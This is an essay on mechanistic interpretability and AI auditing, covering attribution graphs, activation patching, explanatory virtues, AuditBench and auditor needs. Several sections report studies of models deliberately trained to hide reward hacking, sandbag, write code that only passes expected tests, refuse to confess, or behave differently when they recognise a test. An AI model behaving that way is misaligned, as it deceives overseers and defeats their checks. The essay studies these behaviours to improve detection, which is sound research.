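| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

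The last intervention explains why the model answered "Austin" (the fact) rather than "Sacramento" (the foil). The cited difference is that the Texas features were active rather than the California ones. This is better evidence than suppression alone, because almost any damage to the network might stop it from producing "Austin", but it is hard to see why the swap would produce the capital of California unless those features carried information about the state.

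The experiment doesn't show whether the shortcut, the direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", could have produced the answer by itself. The researchers suppressed the Texas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values, which goes further than switching them off. If the features had merely been inactive, the shortcut might still have produced "Austin".

### What the finding leaves out

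Error nodes stand for calculations that nobody has interpreted. In the Dallas case, enough of the computation could be interpreted to give an account of it, but sometimes almost none can. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

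The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. Claude was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended and correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that responds to text following a "B" and is active on the correct answer. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

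Interpretability explanations also leave out inactive features, unless researchers already suspect that they matter. For example, Claude has features that promote saying it can't answer, and these are suppressed when it recognises a name. Researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

The account starts from a finished model and a single prompt, so it doesn't explain how training produced the Texas features or establish that Claude handles other states in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and say they can't guarantee that the mechanisms are more general. *ADAG* (2026) gives some later support for this one, reporting a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer.

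Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are all successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Whether an omission matters depends on the question. A reader who wants to know whether Claude ever takes an intermediate step doesn't need the attention patterns or the training history, but one who wants to know whether it would answer correctly for every state needs results from other prompts.

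### How the comparison prompt changes the finding

The California swap is related to a more common technique called *activation patching*. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run both, then run the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", copying that activation was enough to shift the answer in that setting.

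Researchers often report the size of the shift as a share of the original gap:

score = (patched − comparison) / (original − comparison).

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the Eiffel Tower run and 0.1 in the Colosseum run, and that patching raises the 0.1 to 0.5. The score is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Patching is close to an experimental version of Lipton's Difference Condition. Both prompts ask where a landmark is, so the activations that represent this request should be much the same, and copying them will change little. These activations still help cause the answer, but this comparison can't reveal that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises researchers to choose a second prompt that removes the relevant information but is otherwise as similar as possible to the first.

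A different comparison prompt can produce a different finding about the same output. If we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", we are asking why Claude said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the answer is about Texas. If we replace "capital" with "largest city", we are asking why it said "Austin" rather than "Houston". Both prompts now involve Texas, so the answer should be about the features for capitals.

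*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the comparison prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments used one comparison that changed the letter of the correct option and another that changed its content. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate circuits in which the organisers fixed the comparison for every prompt. This made the entries comparable, but only on the contrasts the organisers had chosen.

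The direction of patching also affects what an experiment tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring an original activation in the comparison run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while putting a comparison activation into the original run tests whether the original one was necessary. When either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, each can pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test. Researchers can also knock out a component by setting it to zero, to its average value or to its value on another prompt, and this choice may change which circuit they find.

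Naming a component without giving the comparison prompt may therefore answer a question the listener didn't ask, as Willy Sutton's reply to the priest did.

### Explanations for a particular interpreter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts the interpreter already has, the kinds of explanation she finds easy to follow, and what she wants to do, since a crude intervention may need much less detail than a guarantee about the model's performance. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that she must also choose how to measure precision.

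They do not think that truth is relative to the interpreter. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own activations, layer by layer. Matching the model's output is not enough. "Claude memorised the answer" correctly predicts the output "Austin", but it is unfaithful if the Texas features caused that output. As with the road death, the audience affects only which of the real causes an explainer should cite.

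In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi list *explanatory virtues*, properties that they consider reliable signs of truth:

| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions that rule out a lot |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given background theory |
| Descriptiveness | It fits each observation taken separately |
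| Co-explanation | It fits the observations jointly better than it fits them one by one |
| Power | It makes strong predictions about individual observations |
| Unification | Its predictions connect different observations |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It posits few things, takes few words to state or needs only a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that its inventors didn't have |
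| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that could turn out to be false |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it would make it less accurate or more complicated |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

"Evaluating Explanations: An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability" treats simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important qualities for choosing between explanations. It rates circuit analysis highly for accuracy and falsifiability but poorly for unification, fruitfulness and lawfulness, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time.

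One measure of simplicity is |E|_B, the length of an explanation E given a background theory B. If B is what the listener already knows, the same explanation is shorter for an expert than for a beginner. Most of the other explanatory virtues don't vary with the audience, so they are better for deciding whether to believe an explanation than how much of it to pass on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want such a list partly because researchers can't always use existing tests to choose between rival explanations. They cite a case where two research teams studied the same kind of model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, though each explanation appeared valid.

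### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Among several ways to do this, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods give the same answer but compute different intermediate values.

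They applied the field's own standards both by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and by starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

| What they looked for | Test it had to pass | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit gives the right output by itself every time | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | The gates are consistent with the neurons' activations | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
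| Places in the network where either of two algorithms could be running | Matching interventions on the algorithm and the network always have the same effect | 159 |

Both algorithms passed the last test, and most of the explanations that passed were incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out.

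These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

Makou and colleagues tested five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable settings). The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by adding D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the words were and ran an automatic search for circuits several times, finding 75 in total. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance.

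This problem is milder than the one in the XOR network, because the circuits differ in their wiring but seem to carry out the same computation. Still, a finding can be right about the computation but list connections that another run of the same search would not reproduce. Makou and colleagues did not look for differences between features within a component, where separate mechanisms might still exist.

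### When usefulness is not enough

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that explanations are good enough as long as each one helps us predict or control the model. They mention a dispute about interventions that may work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered, among other things, that the explanations still help people predict and manipulate the model's behavior.

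The reply works for someone who only wants to steer a model and has tested the steering on the kinds of prompts she cares about, but it fails for at least four other purposes.

An engineer may want to permanently remove a behaviour that either of two circuits can produce. If the explanation she has covers only one circuit, she may disable that one and leave the other working. Similarly, the woman in the earlier example could repair her wiring and still lose her house to a fire started by the heater.

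She may also need to predict what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions. Apart from small random variations, the XOR network had only four possible inputs, so researchers could check them all. Nobody can check every input to a language model, and two explanations that predict the same behavior on every tested prompt may predict different behavior on the next one.

Sometimes the listener wants to know how a model reaches its decisions. One explanation of a lending model might be that it infers applicants' ethnicity and uses it to decide, and another that it uses only their income. Both may predict its past decisions equally well, but a court hearing a discrimination case needs to know which is true.

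The fourth purpose is to show that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the methods would have missed a problem.

An explainer who can't choose between the explanations that pass the tests can still report what those explanations have in common. If all of them include ethnicity, the court may not need to know where in the network the model represents it. For circuits, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections found in most runs.

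### Judging interpretability by its use

Many researchers now want to judge interpretability by what people can do with it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now works directly on safety problems and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new methods only if those fail. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

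Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard. They count a finding as actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely researchers have specified the action and how well those researchers have tested it. They also want researchers to name the intended audience, since a clinician may need to know which symptoms a diagnosis relied on, while a policymaker may need a summary of whether the whole system is fair. "Layers 7 and 9 interact together" is of little use even to a developer trying to fix a fault. But they don't claim that exploratory research has no value.

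This standard, like the stopping rule, judges information by the difference it makes to a decision. The standard has drawn several objections. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports DeepMind's change of direction but warns that the harder researchers work to improve results on a proxy task, the less the task may reflect the original problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that rewarding successful interventions will crowd out attempts to understand models. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories.

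The XOR network results suggest a more specific objection to judging a finding by its use. All 159 placements of the two algorithms predicted the effects of interventions perfectly, so success at predicting and controlling the network could not have shown which was right. Judging by use is reasonable when the test resembles the listener's intended use, but a successful steering experiment is poor evidence for the court in the lending case.

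By late 2026 researchers had automated some of the work without removing its main limitations. *ADAG* describes a system that groups the features in an attribution graph and writes descriptions of them, tasks that people had done by hand for the original Dallas finding. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes another that uses a language model to write four or five variations on a prompt, keeping its structure but changing the people or places. But attribution graphs remain approximate, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes when it uses one as evidence about how Claude reaches a medical diagnosis. Orgad and colleagues add that most interpretability methods require access to a model's internal settings, which the developers of the most powerful models often keep private. People outside those companies must then rely on the findings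 the developers choose to publish.

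## What experiments show about the findings auditors can use

Auditors usually can't check the conclusions they draw from an interpretability finding, because nobody knows for certain why the model behaved as it did. Researchers get around this with *auditing games*, in which they train a fault into a language model and then test whether people or programs that don't know what the fault is can find it.

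### Human teams looking for a planted fault

In one of these games, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model detected the objective.

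The result shows that people can find a concealed objective, but the number of winning teams is weak evidence of how much interpretability contributed. Marks and colleagues also used methods that don't look inside the model, such as having it write the user's side of a conversation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) list this game among the settings where interpretability tools clearly helped, but add that planted faults can be unusually easy to spot because the training often leaves concepts active that are unrelated to the conversation.

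The investigators did worse in a second game, where they had to find models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. They acknowledge that ten models and a single team were too few to estimate detection rates, and that a technique that works once the investigators know the answer may not have worked before that.

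Auditing games with human teams are hard to refine because once a team has learned what the fault was, researchers can't have it replay the game with a different tool.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each audit afresh. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third is sceptical about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation.

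The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour or with such examples plus a penalty for confessing. Using every combination of these methods for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

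The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

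Five of the twelve extra tools were *white-box*, meaning they read or altered the target's activations. The other seven were *black-box* and used only its inputs and outputs. The table gives the overall success rates from the paper's text.

| Extra tool | What the agent gets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
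| User sampling, with generated prompts | The target writes messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The target has to begin its reply with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without generated prompts | The agent has to devise its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Records of 50 test conversations that another auditing program held with the target | 30.9% |
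| Steering towards honesty | The target's normal reply and a steered one | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had not been penalised for confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points on models that had been penalised for confessing.

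Interpretability did help in some cases. On one of the models that were sceptical about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs without a tool. It succeeded in eight when it could see labels for the target's active features, because labels about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

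The best black-box tools worked well largely because a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the target's responses, so the agent only had to read them. Text completion may also have suited these targets. It succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents about their behaviour. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

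AuditBench doesn't establish that black-box methods are better in general. These methods also aren't necessarily available to the public, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply.

### When good evidence does not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each one on a fixed set of prompts, gave the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked it to guess the behaviour. Separately, they told a different model the right answer and asked whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did little to help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

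According to the researchers' own analysis, only some of the failures behind this gap suggest that correct information can be inadequate for its recipient.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, it never called the tool. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. If the agent never obtained a piece of evidence, its results can't show that the evidence was inadequate.

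In other runs the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target had a goal of self-preservation. Even accurate summaries can do harm if they take up time that the investigator would have spent better. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent then followed false leads because the confessions were untrue, not because they were badly suited to the agent.

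The clearest examples of correct but inadequate information come from runs in which the agent saw relevant evidence but didn't realise what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target became more excited as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

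Someone who already knows about the cheating can easily see why the feature matters, but an investigator who doesn't know has to think of the right hypothesis among many. The model that rated the evidence had been given the answer, much as the people who rated treasure-hunt directions had the map. For the same reason, an explainer who knows what is wrong with a model may overestimate how much an auditor will learn from her finding.

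Even these cases don't show whether the agent lacked information or skill. A more capable investigator might have worked out the cheating from the same feature. Comparing the tools with and without generated prompts doesn't show this either, because the prompts gave the agent more evidence as well as saving it work. A better test would keep the evidence the same and add one sentence connecting the feature to the behaviour. If the agent then succeeded more often, the missing connection would be a likely cause of the failure. AuditBench includes no such test, and its main results come from one investigator and one base model.

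### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on odd behaviour that arose naturally. For example, when the model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the errors.

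An AI system called the predictor read the original conversation and a description of a change like this one, then estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour substantially. The researchers had already tried each change, so they could score the predictions. In some conditions the predictor could also use one of three tools that translate activations into words: an activation oracle, a tool that lists active features with labels, or a tool that writes a free-form description of each activation.

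None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a set of 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool lowered the score by 0.005 to 0.012, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from three companies. This makes it less likely that the tools failed only because the reader was weak, as one might suspect of the small model in AuditBench.

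The outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them as cause and effect. When another model checked the outputs of the tool that writes free descriptions, it found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the change did alter the behaviour. Much of the other content repeated what the predictor could already read in the conversation. The predictor was therefore much like the questioner who knew about Mr Johansson's job but not about the dangers of asbestos.

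An auditor can also learn nothing new from a finding because she would have guessed it. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers had used the free-description tool to discover a cause. In one, a model had ignored a faulty calculator and reported the correct answer because it had already worked it out. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. In the calculator case, they named it first every time. An auditor who can already think of the likely causes needs evidence that helps her choose between them.

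These results cover only interpretability findings that come from reading activations. The predictor could not intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This ruled out steering and activation patching, and the researchers did not test attribution graphs. A finding like the one about Dallas and Texas includes what caused what, so it might have helped where a list of active concepts did not.

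### Experts and novices

Few of the studies with human readers concern interpretability. Eidt and Feldhus (2026) come closest in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. They built a website that presents three kinds of analysis, including circuit diagrams, with plain-language explanations written by an AI model. Eighteen computer science students used it and answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind of analysis.

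| Previous experience with language models | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.98 |
| Expert | 1.00 |

The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the explanations helped novices catch up. But with only 18 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the questions were so easy that novices got fewer than one in nine wrong. The researchers don't report how students did without the explanations. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context, which readers of a published finding could not do.

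Ratings of explanations seem to depend more on expertise. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices were more satisfied than experts with a system's explanations, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of how detailed and complete the explanations were. They may have needed more, or just been better at noticing what was missing.

A study of people taking a test with an AI assistant fits the second possibility. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements, while novices often didn't notice them. The novices also wrote longer questions with more jargon, which made them look like experts. A system that judged their expertise from those questions might have given them answers that were too short and too technical.

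Explanations can make errors harder to catch. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. People were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong, if they saw an explanation with each one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

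The effect of expertise is also hard to isolate. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested explanations on medical staff with expertise in dermatology and on 104 lay people, but the lay people were playing blackjack, so any difference between the groups could be due to the task. Someone can also be an expert in one respect and a novice in another. A lawyer auditing a lending model, for example, may know far more than its developers about discrimination but far less about activations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. It finds that subject experts care more about how a model works overall than about why it made one recommendation, whereas AI experts want details of how it was trained and tested.

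### What people in different roles wanted explained

For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They included former military personnel, government and private-sector scientists, and independent consultants. All had postgraduate degrees and were at least mid-career.

Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. They needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They also needed access to other people, such as engineers and vendors they trusted, to form a satisfactory picture of a system. A short explanation is less risky when the reader can ask follow-up questions, which an auditor who has only a published report can't do.

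Some interviewees had to both understand the system and explain it to someone else. An explanation may be enough for an engineer's own work but leave her unable to answer her manager's questions. Job titles were a poor guide to such needs. Sixteen of the 18 interviewees had worked in more than one role, and people in the same group could have different responsibilities. Hoffman and colleagues therefore doubt that developers can match one kind of explanation to each group.

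These interviews are useful for finding out what people think they need, but they don't show whether getting the explanations they asked for would have improved their judgements.

### Studies of human auditors

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied 71 people who tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, with and without AI assistance. Their attacks succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time on average with help and 4.0 per cent without it. The help included a program that flagged possible failures and another that drafted the report, and the auditors often accepted the programs' output with few changes.

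Four professionals who work on responsible AI then examined the records of these audits. Besides a summary of the failures, they wanted to know what the audit had covered, how it had produced each finding and whether an attack would still work after a fix. The findings were about the chatbot's behaviour, not its internal workings, but an auditor who read that a certain circuit causes a certain fault would have the same questions.

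A search of recent work found no study that compares the judgements auditors with different levels of expertise reach from the same interpretability finding, though it may have missed one. Research on explanations more generally has a similar gap. The systematic review *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) found that studies assessing transparency included almost no AI experts.

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) proposes an experiment that researchers could adapt. Reviewers would receive findings from a program that checks whether people with disabilities can use a website. The findings would come as a bare verdict, a verdict with an explanation, or a report linked to a record of what the program did. The researchers would measure how often reviewers rejected incorrect findings, how often they could reproduce real problems and how much effort this took, while accounting for their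 expertise. The paper warns that detailed records may help specialists but burden everyone else.

In interpretability, researchers could plant a fault in a model and give the same finding about the fault to interpretability specialists and to auditors from other fields. Some participants would need to receive a false finding instead, because otherwise an auditor who believed whatever she read would score as well as one who understood the finding.

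## What a finding must contain for auditors with different expertise

Until someone runs such an experiment, we have to infer an auditor's needs from what she already knows and what she has to decide. Both vary widely among auditors of the most advanced AI models.

### Who audits the most advanced models

In autumn 2026 the leading developers began letting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with some of an employee's access, work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has such access and will publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged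 information or the model's architecture.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. They include METR; Apollo Research, which studies the risk that models covertly work against their developers; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose well but says the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

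From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), no other American state had required this. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill's House sponsor expected small specialist firms and large accounting firms to do the audits. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An accountant, like the lawyer auditing a lending model, may know little about activations.

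Regulators are another audience. The public will see redacted summaries of the Illinois audits, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act treats explainability as essential but gives no specific guidance on how to achieve it for an audit. The paper also distinguishes explainability from *auditability*, which means someone independent can check a system against a standard. Good records may make such a check possible even when nobody can fully explain the system.

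### Explanatory pragmatism

The closest framework for deciding what these auditors need comes from medical AI. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) hold that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences for its purpose. The audience must be able to use the facts, not just know them. Someone who has read in a textbook that hard disks store programs and that heat damages components doesn't understand computers if she can't use this to work out why one stopped.

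They recommend asking four questions about any claim that a system is explainable:

1. Who needs the explanation, and for what purpose?
2. What inferences does this audience have to draw?
3. What information does it need in order to draw them?
4. Who will supply that information?

Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. It combines just nine inputs with a simple formula, and its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson reach a different verdict for each purpose.

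| Purpose | What the audience has to infer | Is the model explainable enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Further research | How the model's correlations relate to earlier findings about the brain | Yes |
| Using the model at a new hospital | Whether the same correlations hold for different patients | Not fully, because nobody knows enough about what produces them |
| Treating a patient | How to weigh the prediction against other evidence, such as a blood test | Not fully, because doctors may not know whether both reflect the same process in the body |

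They also describe five obstacles to explaining a system. The explainer may keep information secret, the audience may not know the technical vocabulary, or the model may be too complicated to reason about. The audience may also lack the *domain knowledge* to draw further conclusions, or a *semantic mapping*, which relates events in the model to things the audience has concepts for.

They illustrate the last two with a hypothetical system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in certain pixels of camera images. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, they don't correspond to anything we recognise, so we lack a semantic mapping. If they show a car park in another part of the city, we know what they depict but not what it has to do with the junction, so we lack domain knowledge.

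In this framework, the people discussing whether the system is explainable set the relevant purpose, which may differ from what the audience wants. An overworked auditor may want only a document to file, but the people who rely on her audit need her to notice a misleading test. For auditors, the working definition of adequacy should therefore refer to the purpose of the audit.

Nyrup and Robinson accept a version of Kitcher and Salmon's objection about astrology. If a patient's relatives believed in astrology and the explanation's only purpose were to give them a coherent story, a false story about the stars could be a good explanation. They reply that people nearly always want the truth as well, and that we can criticise anyone who doesn't by challenging their purpose. This seems too lenient for audits. A developer could claim that its report was meant to reassure customers, and an auditor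 would have to successfully challenge that purpose before she could call a false report a bad explanation. Requiring the truth from the start is simpler, and the definition of a partial explanation already does this.

*Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) revises the framework to treat explanation as an interaction as well as a transfer of information. Nyrup and colleagues argue that an explanation's quality depends both on its faithfulness to the model and on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman describes a similar argument that she makes with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They want researchers to design and test each explanation for a stated use, defined with statistical decision theory. This is close to Harding and colleagues' approach, and we can apply it to interpretability findings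 too.

### One finding and three auditors

This example and its figures are invented. A developer gives its model 1,000 harmful requests, and the model declines 96 per cent of them. The developer's interpretability team finds a pattern in the activations that tends to appear when a text looks like a test. When the team suppresses this pattern and repeats the requests, the model declines 81 per cent.

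Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. One is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Suppose the developer has promised that the model will decline at least 90 per cent of such requests in ordinary use, and three auditors read the finding.

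| | Interpretability researcher | Evaluation engineer | Compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did refusals fall to 81 per cent when the team suppressed this representation, rather than stay at 96? | Why did the model decline 96 per cent, rather than the share it would decline in a test it didn't recognise? | Why did the model score above 90 per cent, rather than below? |
| Relevant knowledge | How suppression works and how it can mislead | How people write and score tests | What the developer promised and what counts as evidence |
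| Decision | Whether to use the same method on the next model | Whether to rebuild the test | Whether to accept the test as evidence that the developer kept its promise |

The researcher needs to know how the team found the representation. If all the test texts they used were formal and all the ordinary ones were informal, they may have found a representation of formality. She also needs to know how strongly they suppressed it, because pushing a feature far below zero can have effects that removing it would not. The report doesn't need to explain what an activation is or why it matters that models recognise tests.

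The engineer needs to know which requests the model declined at first and accepted after the suppression. If most of them began with the same stock phrase, she may only have to rewrite that phrase. She also needs evidence that the suppression did not simply damage the model. The report can leave out which layers the team altered, since she won't be altering them.

The compliance auditor needs to know that nobody has measured how often the model declines such requests in ordinary use. She also needs to know who checked the finding and whether they were independent of the developer. She does not need the layers, the strength of the suppression or the list of requests.

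### What one control result is worth

Suppose the team also suppressed an unrelated representation by the same amount, as a control, and the refusal rate stayed close to 96 per cent. This would be evidence against the rival explanation that any suppression this strong damages the model and makes it refuse less often.

To calculate how much the control should change each auditor's mind, suppose there was a 90 per cent chance of this result if the representation of being tested caused the fall, and a 15 per cent chance if general damage did. The engineer began with a probability of 0.6 that the representation was the cause. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

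(0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.54/0.60 = 0.9.

The researcher had seen the same method work on earlier models and began at 0.95. The same calculation takes her only to 0.99.

Whether this matters depends on what each of them has to decide. Suppose rebuilding the test takes the engineer 3 units of work and saves her 4 if the representation was the cause. At a probability of 0.6, the expected saving is 2.4, so she leaves the test alone. At 0.9 it is 3.6, so she rebuilds it. By the stopping rule, a report for her must include the control. The researcher would use the method on the next model at any probability above 0.9, so the control doesn't change her decision.

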